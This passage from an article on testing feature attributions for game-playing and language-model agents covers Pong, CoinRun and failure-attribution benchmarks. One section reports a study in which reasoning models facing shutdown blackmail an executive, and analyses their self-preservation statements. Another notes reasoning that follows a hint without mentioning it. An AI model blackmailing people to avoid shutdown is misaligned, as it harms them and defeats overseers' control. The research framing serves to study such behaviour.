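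The change in the first action probabilities is evidence about behaviour. The change in return is harder to interpret, because the edit may make the game harder or easier. For example, moving the ball to a far corner could make any player lose a point. The experimenter therefore needs reference scores for the altered game, such as those of people or of agents trained on it.

### Pong agents that follow the opponent

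Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents whose decisions people can read. The agents locate the objects on the screen, compute relations such as the distance between two of them, and choose an action with a decision tree. In Pong, one agent's tree compared the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball. This works because the built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996.

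The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Both the readable agents and ordinary pixel-based ones fell to about the level of random play. The game was still playable, since a readable agent trained without any information about the opponent could play both versions. In normal Pong, that agent scored 17.5 points, about the same as the agent that had this information, which scored 17.2. But hiding a paddle is close to masking it, and the pixel-based agents may have failed partly because the half-empty court looked strange.

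Attribution maps had not given a clear warning. Maps for PPO and DQN agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. They correctly included the opponent's paddle but did not show that the agents would fail without it. Greydanus and colleagues did infer from their Pong maps that their agent had overfitted to its particular opponent, but the maps did not single out the opponent's paddle as the cue.

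Delfosse and colleagues call the problem previously unknown, though *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested it in a home-made version of Pong. Agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball often won with the full 21 points. Against a person, or an opponent that tracked the ball only when it was approaching, they did no better than random. The difficulty of the second programmed opponent doesn't fully explain this, since an agent trained against it scored up to 15 points.

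### Easier games and lower scores

The HackAtari tool makes such changes in many Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so the tool edits a game's working memory while the game runs. For its "lazy enemy" version of Pong, it reads the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, it keeps overwriting the opponent's vertical position with the previous value, so the opponent stands still.

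In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used the tool to test agents on 17 games. They focused on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged, because a lower score in a harder game proves little about what the agent relied on. To check the difficulty, they had 128 people play 15 of the games in both original and altered forms.

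| Player | Original Pong | Lazy enemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| C51 (a variant of DQN) | 5 | −13 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO, seeing masks of the objects instead of raw pixels | 18 | 12 |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random actions | −20.6 | −20.6 |

Performance collapsed for most of the pixel-based agents, but not for IMPALA or the agent with object masks. Reliance on the opponent therefore depends on the particular trained agent, so a finding about one Pong agent can't be assumed to hold for another.

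The human comparison is weaker than it looks. In Pong, the uncertainty ranges for the two human scores overlap, and the novices did about as badly as the agents whose performance collapsed. People improved in 13 of the 15 games, but they always played the altered version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice. An example of the instructions also includes a description of the change. *HackAtari* (2024) provides better evidence that the altered games are learnable, because PPO and C51 agents trained on altered games mastered the changes.

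A change can also lower an agent's score by removing its source of points rather than by confusing it. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who can climb to her captive joey or punch monkeys for points. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and falling coconuts, people's average score rose from 460 to 2,431, while PPO's fell from 13,525 to 0. Delfosse and colleagues had found that agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys because this earns more points than climbing. An attribution map that marked the monkeys would have been correct for such an agent.

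Recolouring gave mixed results. Turning all the bricks in Breakout red did not lower the scores of DQN (123 points before, 144 after) or PPO (391 before, 413 after), but it cut the score of i-DQN, a variant of DQN, from 259 to 103. Beylier and colleagues had found that DQN agents could lose almost all their reward when the bricks changed colour. The two studies trained different agents, and red may be a mild change because one row of bricks in the original game is already red. Blüml and colleagues did not test attribution maps against these scores, so their results show how brittle the agents were but not how often maps would have predicted that brittleness.

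### The coin that moved

In CoinRun, the platform game in which Hilton and colleagues blinded an agent to buzzsaws, the coin normally lies at the right end of the level. An agent that reliably collects it may be looking for the coin or just running to the right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then placed the coin at random. The agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

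This is stronger evidence than the collapse in Pong because the agents crossed a whole level safely and went exactly where the coin used to be. A network disturbed by an unfamiliar picture would be unlikely to do that, and might instead stop or run into an enemy.

The success rate alone would not have revealed the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a study of the same failure, a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent did so in 55.50%. Most of these successes were probably accidents, since the coin often lies on the agent's path. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often such accidents happen by treating the coin as invisible. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than this estimate predicted, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

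Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents go for the moved coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them in any position.

Langosco and colleagues also compared the network's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, although the value estimate was highest just before the wall.

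The researchers computed gradient maps only for the value estimate, and only after seeing how the agents behaved, so the maps did not reveal the failure beforehand. The maps marked the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, and the researchers concluded that the coin might still matter somewhat. The maps showed fairly well what the value estimate depended on, but anyone who had used them to predict the agent's actions would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

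The same researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way. Following colour would lead the agent to a different object than following shape, so the result favours colour over shape without relying on a drop in score.

### The same luck in both runs

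In a game with chance events, sharing a random seed does not guarantee that two runs stay comparable. If the altered ball hits a wall and the game draws an extra random number for the bounce, every later chance event gets a different number than it did in the original run. Reserving a separate random number for each kind of event at each step prevents this.

The experimenter also has to choose how to turn a random number into an outcome. Suppose an opponent stays, goes up or goes down with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and an intervention changes these to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. A common procedure lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the segment in which the random number falls. The number 0.35 then gives "stay" in the original run and "up" in the altered one. This switch is odd because the intervention halved the probability of "up" but reduced that of "stay" by only a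 quarter.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, use a rule that excludes such switches. For each possible next state $j$, it draws a number $g_j$ from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and it selects

$$s_{t+1}=\arg\max_j\big[\log p(j\mid s_t,a_t)+g_j\big].$$

This produces each state with exactly its probability $p$. Both runs use the same $g_j$, so an outcome changes only to one whose probability has risen relative to that of the original outcome. In the example, "stay" can become "down" but never "up". If the random numbers for a recorded episode weren't saved, the experimenter can sample values of $g_j$ that would have produced the recorded events, then replay the episode with a different action or state.

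The rule is an assumption that data cannot confirm, because many causal models give the same probabilities in every situation but differ on what would have happened in a particular episode. The choice of rule matters less for simulated pairs that start from the same saved state. It affects individual pairs and the noise in the comparison, but not the average effect, since each run by itself still follows the game's probabilities.

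### Effects through actions and effects through states

Moving an object changes what the agent does next, but it also changes the game directly. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, separate these two routes for the effect of an agent's action. Their idea also applies to an edited state. Let $Y(x,\mathbf a)$ be the return from the original state ($x=0$) or the altered one ($x=1$) when the later actions follow the list $\mathbf a$. If $\mathbf a^0$ and $\mathbf a^1$ are the actions from the two runs, then

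$$Y(1,\mathbf a^1)-Y(0,\mathbf a^0)=\underbrace{[Y(0,\mathbf a^1)-Y(0,\mathbf a^0)]}_{\text{through later actions}}+\underbrace{[Y(1,\mathbf a^1)-Y(0,\mathbf a^1)]}_{\text{through state changes}}.$$

Calculating the terms requires a third run that starts from the original state and replays the actions from the altered run. Suppose the original run earns 10 points, the altered run 4 and the third run 7. The total effect is −6 points, with −3 from the change in actions (10 to 7) and −3 from the change in starting state (7 to 4).

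The division depends on whether the state changes or the action changes are counted first. If the original actions would earn only 2 points from the altered state, it is equally correct to attribute −8 to the state changes and +2 to the actions. The agent's adjustments helped it in the altered game, though they would have hurt it in the original. A negative action term therefore doesn't prove that the agent reacted badly.

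If an edit to the environment doesn't change any input an agent uses, the agent will choose the same actions with and without the edit. A difference in actions therefore shows that some input the agent uses has changed, though not necessarily the edited variable itself. For example, if an experimenter moves the ball in Pong, the opponent soon follows it, and an agent that watches only the opponent will then respond as if it had seen the ball. Only the first few actions after the edit, before the opponent has moved, can show whether the agent watches the ball or the opponent.

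### Valid states that the agent has never met

Editing the game's state keeps each screen consistent, but the screens can still be unlike those the agent saw in training. When Atrey and colleagues made the Amidar score count down from 3,000, the agent may have been as far from its training experience as it would be with a masked screen.

The lazy enemy in Pong has the same weakness. A correlation of 0.996 leaves less than 1% of the variance in the paddle's height unexplained by the ball's height. If that height has a standard deviation of 40 pixels, the paddle's typical departure from where the ball's height would place it is about 3.6 pixels. A paddle frozen 40 pixels away is therefore a very rare sight. (The figure comes from games with a random player, and a trained agent's games could differ somewhat.)

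As with the arrow and distance on the road signs, only a state that breaks the usual pairing can show which feature the agent uses, and any such state is unfamiliar. An experimenter can still choose a test in which reliance on a feature and disruption by the unfamiliar state predict different actions. In Pong, an agent that follows the opponent should move its paddle towards the frozen paddle's height, whereas an agent that is merely disrupted has no particular reason to. The published Pong results give scores, and a score of −15 fits both explanations, whereas the CoinRun results describe where the agents went.

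Several checks show how unfamiliar an intervention is:

- *Matching.* The experimenter looks for saved states from normal play that resemble the altered one in all the variables that matter together, not just one at a time.
- *Telling the states apart.* A classifier learns to distinguish altered states from normal ones. If it does no better than chance on new examples, the two sets are probably similar. If it succeeds easily, the altered states have some recognisable difference, which may or may not matter to the agent.
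- *Changing the size.* A series of larger and larger edits shows whether the response grows smoothly or the agent breaks down at some point.
- *Following the later states.* The experimenter records how soon the altered run returns to situations that are common in normal play. A loss that continues long after that is unlikely to be a direct reaction to the strange starting state.

Human judgement is a poor substitute for these checks. People often don't notice when the shields in Space Invaders move one pixel to the right, but when Blüml and colleagues made this change, DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314. A three-pixel shift reduced it to 475. PPO's score changed less, from 1,406 in the original game to 1,533 after the one-pixel shift and 1,158 after the three-pixel shift.

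A control intervention can also help explain why an agent fails. *JAXtari* (2026), an easily modified reimplementation of Atari games, includes versions of Pong in which the opponent moves at random, stands still after its shot, or has a different horizontal position. The horizontal shift makes the picture unusual but leaves the opponent's height as informative as before. If an agent copes with the shift but fails against the random opponent, it probably fails because the opponent's height is no longer informative. If it fails at both, the experimenter learns much less, because the unusual picture could also explain the failures.

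### Side effects and missing simulators

An edit may change more than the experimenter intended, a problem Atrey and colleagues describe as "fat-hand". In Pong, the lazy enemy no longer follows the ball while the ball approaches the agent, but this also leaves the enemy in a worse position for the next return. This side effect is harmless to the test because a weaker enemy should raise the agent's score. In Kangaroo, removing the danger also removed most of the points the agents were earning.

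Comparing all the simulator's variables immediately after the edit, and again one step later, reveals many unintended changes. The experimenter can also run a sham intervention by saving the state, writing the variable's existing value back into it, and running the simulator with and without this write. The two runs should be identical at every step. If they differ, the saved state is incomplete or the runs are using different random numbers, and the real comparison would be unreliable too.

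All of this requires a simulator that can save, edit and resume a run. With a real robot, an experimenter can move an object and watch the response, but can't return to the same moment and run it again without the change. Comparisons so need many trials in random order, and they give only average effects.

Experimenters who can't access the simulator's state can still edit the image the agent sees. Atrey and colleagues point out that they could have made every intervention in their Breakout study by rearranging pixels, though with more work. If the edited image is exactly what the game would have drawn, the agent's first response is the same as in a true intervention. But the edit doesn't change the game's state, so the next frame will show the bricks back where they were.

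*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* describes a method that uses a generative network to automatically create game images that resemble the current one but would lead the agent to choose a different action. These images may look more natural than masked frames, but the network doesn't enforce the rules of the game. It may also change several things at once, because it searches for an image that changes the action without holding every other variable fixed. An experimenter who can reproduce the change in a simulator can find out whether the state is possible and what the agent does next.

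## How are attributions tested for language-model agents?

A language-model agent writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If the agent calls a tool, such as a search engine, the result becomes part of the input too. In the terms used for game agents, the text so far is the observation, each new token or tool call is an action, and the full transcript is the trajectory.

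Deleting part of a transcript therefore causes the same two problems as masking part of a game screen. Suppose an agent handling a complaint writes that company policy caps refunds at 50 dollars, and then issues a refund of 50 dollars. If an experimenter deletes only the sentence about the cap, nothing in the transcript explains the figure, and the model would rarely have written such a transcript. If the experimenter also deletes everything after that sentence and lets the agent continue, the agent may look up the policy again or refund the full price, and either action would change its later inputs.

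### Fluent replacements for important words

Most early tests of text attributions erased the highest-ranked words or replaced them with a blank symbol. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) replaced them with fluent text. They used a language model, Gemma-2b, to classify film reviews and news stories. A second model, the editor, received each text with the top-ranked 10% of tokens blanked out and tried to change the classifier's answer by filling the gaps. If the answer stayed the same, they blanked out another 10%, up to half the text. They counted an attribution method as more faithful if the editor had to replace fewer tokens to change the answer.

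A text counted as off-distribution if the classifier assigned it a lower probability than almost all of 200 original texts. In a test on a general-purpose version of Gemma, words in short film reviews were ranked by a gradient method. Of the resulting texts, 95% of those with mask symbols were off-distribution, compared with 20% of those with words erased and only 1% to 8% of those from the three editors. For a version trained further on the reviews, hardly any texts were off-distribution, even with masks. The extra training may have made that version's probabilities a poor way to detect odd text, so this result doesn't prove that masks are harmless to it.

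With one of the editors, the gradient method needed to mask an average of 33.5% of the tokens for the further-trained classifier, compared with 44.6% for a random ranking. For the general-purpose version, the figures were 41.4% and 44.8%. On news stories, no method consistently beat a random ranking.

The editor chooses text to push the model toward a particular answer, whereas conditional removal averages over the text that would normally fill the gap. An edit can therefore add evidence for the new answer as well as remove evidence for the old one. The protocol also covers only single classifications, where the model's output never becomes its next input.

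### Regenerating from a chosen sentence

*Resampling* is the main way to avoid the gaps that deletion leaves in longer outputs. The experimenter cuts the transcript at a chosen point, lets the model write many new continuations, and compares the final answers with and without the step being tested. The continuations don't have these gaps because the model writes them itself.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied this to a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. For each sentence $S_i$, they generated 100 continuations from just before it and compared them with 100 that kept it. Some new continuations began with a sentence that meant much the same as $S_i$, so they used only those whose first sentence $T_i$ was sufficiently different in meaning. The importance of $S_i$ is

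$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\big],\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p'\|p]=\sum_a p'(a)\ln\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)},$$

where $A$ is the final answer with the sentence and $A'$ the answer without it. Suppose the model is right in 80% of the continuations with the sentence and 40% of those without it, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The importance is then 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. The measure resembles the advantage of an action in a game.

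The experimenters chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and analysed one correct and one incorrect solution to each. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had more influence than those that recalled facts or did calculations. An older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, instead ranked calculations highest.

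The tests differ on a problem about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Five digits at four bits each would give 20, but the first bit is a leading zero, so the answer is 19. The model's expected accuracy fell as it worked toward 20, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where it planned to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. Forcing an answer at that point misses the effect because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

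Bogdan and colleagues also tried a form of masking that blocks later text from attending to a sentence. They acknowledge that this gives the model off-distribution information, so they compared the results with resampling. The average rank correlation between the two methods was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The methods should disagree somewhat, because blocking attention is meant to isolate direct effects, while resampling measures total effects.

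### Deleted content that comes back

A model can drop a sentence and express the same idea a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. In their main scenario, a company plans to shut down an AI assistant that has read emails revealing that the executive in charge is having an affair. They took 20 transcripts ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. A sentence's *resilience* is the number of times they had to resample before its content stopped reappearing. They also computed a stricter importance score, using only continuations in which the content never reappeared.

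All kinds of sentence seemed about equally important under the ordinary score. Under the stricter score, sentences in which the model planned the blackmail stood out, while statements about self-preservation scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 and disappeared after about one to four resamplings. Macar and colleagues suggest that these statements were rationalisations rather than causes of the blackmail, but warn that the text may not show everything that happens inside the model.

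A weakness of the stricter score is that it selects continuations by what happens later in them. This may account for part of the high score for planning, because a continuation in which no blackmail plan ever appears will rarely end in blackmail. The low score for self-preservation is harder to explain this way.

Information can also persist without the model restating it. In another experiment, the researchers took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint made a model more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they chose reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, moved its opening sentences into a prompt with no hint, and let the model continue. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Deleting the hint but keeping the text written after it would therefore remove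 only part of the hint's influence, much like blurring the ball in a single Pong frame.

### Hand-edited text and the model's own text

Macar and colleagues tested whether artificial edits give misleading results. They inserted sentences that might deter a model from blackmail or, in a second scenario, from whistleblowing, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concerns. The sentences were written by hand, by other models, or by the same model in a different context. For comparison, they resampled the model at the insertion point until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning.

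The three kinds of borrowed sentence mostly had little effect on the final behaviour. The resampled sentences had larger effects and sometimes eliminated the behaviour. The table gives the percentage of insertions that had no effect on the text immediately around them and the percentage that changed the model's plan in that text. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.

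| Inserted sentence | Blackmail, no effect | Blackmail, plan changed | Whistleblowing, no effect | Whistleblowing, plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 |
| From another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 |

The model ignored resampled sentences about half as often as handwritten ones. But in the blackmail scenario, both kinds changed the immediate plan almost equally often, so most of the difference must arise later, when the model returns to its original plan.

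A handwritten edit may have little effect because its wording is unfamiliar to the model, or because its content is too general to matter. A doubt that the model raises itself probably concerns the plan it is considering, but a handwritten doubt may be less specific. In either case, the small effect is only weak evidence that the idea expressed in the edit is unimportant.

### Deleting one search result

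The same approach works for tool results. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) studied an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times. They deleted each document the agent read, one at a time, and reran the search from that point. They combined the resulting changes in the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns into one score. They also measured how much each document helped a separate reader that saw only the question and that document.

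One question was about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early document named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. It was useless to the separate reader, but it gave the agent the name it needed for its next search. Over 23,322 observations, usefulness to the reader and usefulness to the agent had a rank correlation of −0.026, and 35.7% of the documents helped the agent but not the reader.

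The example is convincing, but 35.7% is a poor estimate of how common such documents are. Only 3.3% of documents helped the separate reader at all, so almost any document that helped the agent would fall into this group. Deleting a document also improved the final answer by an average of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many deletions may have pushed the agent onto a different path that was better or worse by chance. Deleting clearly irrelevant documents, or just reordering the documents, would show how often this happens.

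### Finding the step where a run failed

*Failure attribution* means trying to identify the step that caused a long run to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating language-model agents. The paper defines a decisive error as a step whose correction would turn the failure into a success, and treats the earliest such error as the correct answer.

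However, the labels come from people who read the logs, not from rerunning the tasks with the step corrected. Three experts spent 84 hours in total on the labels, were unsure about 15% to 30% of them, and settled those by discussion. The best automated method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the step only 14.2% of the time.

Accuracy has improved since then. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on a language model's internal activations as it reads a transcript. They compared it with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that judged the steps one by one. Their benchmarks include TraceElephant, which *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method chose the labelled step.

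| Benchmark | Random guess | GPT-5.6 Luna | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically designed systems | 16 | 32 | 45 |
| Who&When, hand-designed system | 6 | 19 | 33 |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 13 | 29 | 36 |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 6 | 16 | 27 |
| AFTraj-2K | 11 | 54 | 84 |
| Who&When Pro | 26 | 64 | 91 |

*FALAT* (2026), which traces dependencies between steps, reports similar results of 46.0% and 29.1% on the two parts of Who&When.

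The scores on AFTraj-2K and Who&When Pro are much higher partly because ReCast trained on other runs from the same benchmarks. The labels in Who&When Pro also come from inserting errors into runs, which makes the position of each error certain, but the insertion can leave clues to that position. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), one part of the benchmark contains no reasoning after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time.

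Human labels are less reliable for long runs because annotators agree less about them. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators labelled 486 failures. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.91 for customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120 steps.

Some failures may have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs. They looked for the first database change that made the correct result unreachable, and found one in only 66 runs (11.1%). In the others, the agent gave up while the task was still possible, and by convention the label goes to the point where it gave up. A rule that always names the last step was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on three parts of their benchmark. On failures with a verified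 decisive step, it did little better than chance. It was right only 12% of the time on the hand-designed part of Who&When, so the shortcut doesn't explain the scores there.

*VERSE* (2026) inserted single faults into 297 successful runs and replayed them to measure whether each fault caused a failure, giving 3,868 valid tests. A model that read the transcripts identified the kind of failure much more reliably than its location. When the fault was that the agent finished too early, the model named the message just after the fault as its location in all 169 cases.

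### Replaying a run with one action changed

Replay can also replace the labels. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method that tries several corrections to a step, reruns everything after it each time, and attributes the failure to that step if at least one correction leads to success. Under this rule, a success that happened by chance can be credited to a correction. If an agent has a 28% chance of succeeding on any rerun without a correction, it would succeed at least once in five reruns about 80% of the time.

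Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for luck with a placebo. Their agents do office work for a simulated online shop. A second model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action $a'$ at step $t$. The experimenters restore the shop to its state before that step, carry out $a'$, and let the original agent continue five times. They do the same with the agent's own action $a_t$, and score the repair as

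$$\hat\rho(t,a')=\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a')-\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a_t),$$

where $Y_j$ is 1 if continuation $j$ succeeds and 0 otherwise. In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. Several models rewrote the email, and all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of the five placebos, for a score of 80 points. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and none of its continuations succeeded, compared with three placebos, for a score of −60.

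Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models on 62 failures, with 51.3 points, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the experimenters restarted runs at random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, so a score without a placebo control could have given models credit for luck. Agreeing with most other models on which step to choose was a poor guide to success. GPT-6 Astra did this most often, on 87% of the failures, but ranked eighth at repairing them.

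Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a successful repair doesn't prove the replaced step caused the failure, because a helpful action can make up for a mistake elsewhere. The replacement also comes from a different model, so the original agent might never have taken that action. The placebo doesn't control for this, because it uses the agent's own action. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) avoids this problem by resampling the step from the original agent and comparing the outcomes. It also applies Shapley values to steps that interact, but its validation used synthetic examples.

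### Where the comparison with games breaks down

Language models are easier to restart than many game-playing agents. A model's next token depends only on its weights, the text so far and a random draw, so the saved transcript is enough to resume from any point. Resampling still takes a lot of computation, which Macar and colleagues consider the main limitation of the method. The solutions in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations from each sentence would require about 14,400 continuations per solution.

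The tools are harder to restart. An agent can't take back an email it has sent, and a web page may have changed since the first run. An experimenter can reuse recorded tool results only until the agent makes a call that wasn't in the original run. After that, the experimenter needs a working copy of the tool.

Canale and Soulis built their shop to be deterministic, and before each intervention they checked that the replay reproduced every earlier observation exactly. TraceElephant likewise provides a reproducible environment with each transcript.

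Experimenters can also use paired runs with shared random numbers, as in simulators. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a method that edits the user's request and replays the episode with the same random draws. The experimenter knows the draws behind the model's words, because the agent generated them, but has to infer those behind the environment's responses. If that inference is wrong, a difference between the two runs may come from the environment rather than the edited request.

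## Which test supports which claim?

Two correctly run tests can give opposite answers about the same agent because they test different claims. Real games and language-model agents are too complicated for us to trace such a disagreement exactly, but in a much smaller game we can work out every answer by hand.

### An agent that follows the paddle

The game is a simplified Pong with ten steps. At each step the ball goes left or right with equal probability, and the opponent's paddle always goes to the same side. The agent sees both and has to choose the ball's side. It scores 1 point for each correct choice, and the run ends at its first error. This agent bases its choice only on the paddle, which always matches the ball, so it never makes a mistake and its normal return is 10.

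If something makes the agent right with probability $p$ at each step, it earns its $k$th point only by being right $k$ times in a row. Its expected return is therefore

$$R(p)=\sum_{k=1}^{10}p^k.$$

Suppose an experimenter blanks out the paddle and the network treats the blank as "left". In recorded states the paddle was on the right half the time, so half the actions change. In a rollout the agent goes left at every step and is correct half the time. Its return is $R(0.5)=\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots+\tfrac1{1024}=0.999$.

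An environment intervention that places the paddle at random has the same effect on the return. The agent follows the paddle, matches the ball half the time, and gets a return of about 1.0. The actions are better evidence here than the return, because the agent goes to the paddle's side at every step.

The score alone could even point to the wrong feature. If the experimenter leaves the paddle where it is and moves the ball to a random side, the two again match half the time and the return is again about 1.0. Concluding that the agent watches the ball would be a mistake, because its actions are exactly the same as before and only the correct answers have changed.

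Retraining gives a different result. A new agent that can't see the paddle learns to read the ball and scores 10, and one that can't see the ball learns to read the paddle and also scores 10.

### Why the paddle's credit can be 4.5 or 9

Suppose conditional removal hides the paddle while the ball is on the left. Every matching state from normal play has the paddle on the left too, and the agent goes left in all of them. The averaged policy is therefore always right and scores 10. It also scores 10 with only the ball hidden. With both hidden it picks a side at random and scores about 1.0. The Shapley credit for the paddle is then

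$$\phi_{\text{paddle}}=\tfrac12(10-1.0)+\tfrac12(10-10)=4.5,$$

and the credit for the ball is the same.

Under marginal removal with the paddle hidden, the agent follows a randomly drawn paddle and scores about 1.0 even though the ball is visible. With the ball hidden, it scores 10. The credits become

$$\phi_{\text{paddle}}=\tfrac12(10-1.0)+\tfrac12(10-1.0)=9.0,\qquad \phi_{\text{ball}}=\tfrac12(1.0-1.0)+\tfrac12(10-10)=0.$$

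Hiding the paddle lowers this network's score by 9 points and does not lower the score of a policy that makes good use of the ball. The figure of 4.5 is easy to misread because hiding the paddle never lowers the score by that amount.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) contains almost the same example, with two binary features and a model that copies the first, and calls the conditional credit for the unused feature misleading. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) is more favourable to conditional credit, noting that credit spread over correlated features can reveal hidden dependencies.

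*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that the conditional credit also depends on how many copies of a feature the experimenter counts. If the ball in the small game had a shadow that always matched it, the ball, shadow and paddle would get about 3.0 each. The paddle's credit would fall by a third even though the agent had not changed.

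But Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two kinds of removal a catch-22, and they cite an example of how the unrealistic inputs created by marginal removal can mislead. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on real data but behave differently on such inputs, so the attributions make the models look fair.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right choice depends on the application. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends marginal removal when the goal is to explain the model, so 9.0 and 0 are the right credits for a claim about what this network uses.

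### A false sign of reliance

The agent makes no use of the ball's position, but its network still receives those pixels and may react to a strange patch among them. Suppose that blanking the ball makes the agent choose the wrong side on 10% of steps. Its return falls to

$$R(0.9)=0.9+0.81+\dots+0.349=5.86.$$

A recorded-state test would show a modest change in 10% of actions. The rollout shows a loss of 4.1 points out of 10, which looks like strong reliance on a feature the agent doesn't use. Worse, the loss is close to the ball's conditional Shapley credit of 4.5, so someone who ran both tests might think each confirmed the other.

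| Test | Result | Share of unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Blank the paddle in recorded states | Half the actions change | All |
| Blank the paddle in a rollout | Return 1.0 | All |
| Conditional removal of the paddle or the ball | Return 10 | None |
| Shapley credit, conditional removal | Paddle 4.5, ball 4.5 | None |
| Shapley credit, marginal removal | Paddle 9.0, ball 0 | Half, when one feature is hidden |
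| Retrain without the paddle | Return 10 | None for the new agent |
| Place the paddle at random in the game | Return 1.0 | Half |
| Blank the unused ball in a rollout | Return 5.9 | All |

### Four claims and their tests

People who say that a feature "matters" to an agent may mean any of the claims below, and each needs a different test.

| Claim | Test that supports it | Main false positive | Main false negative | Cost |
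|---|---|---|---|---|
| This action depended on the feature | Give the feature another realistic value in that state and record the action | The network reacts to an unfamiliar input | Another feature or the agent's memory supplies the same information | Low: a few runs of the network, plus a simulator to draw the new state |
| This agent's return depends on the feature | Change or mask the feature during rollouts, with controls | The change disrupts the agent or makes the game harder | The change is too brief or too mild to cause errors | Medium: many full runs |
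| The task requires the feature | Train new agents without it | Training fails for some other reason | The mask reveals what it hides | High: several training runs with the feature and several without |
| The agent represents a given concept | Change its internal signals, and test it where the concept and its usual companions come apart | The signal stands for something that normally accompanies the concept | The network spreads the concept over many signals, and the change misses some | Medium to high: access to the network, labelled states and further runs |

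*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) describes an exact search for explaining a single action in games with discrete states. The search finds the smallest changes to a state that would alter the action, and the connected region of states in which the action stays the same. When the ball and paddle are both on the left, the smallest such change is to move the paddle, and the ball can move freely without affecting the action. This is the correct answer for the small agent, and the search requires no masks.

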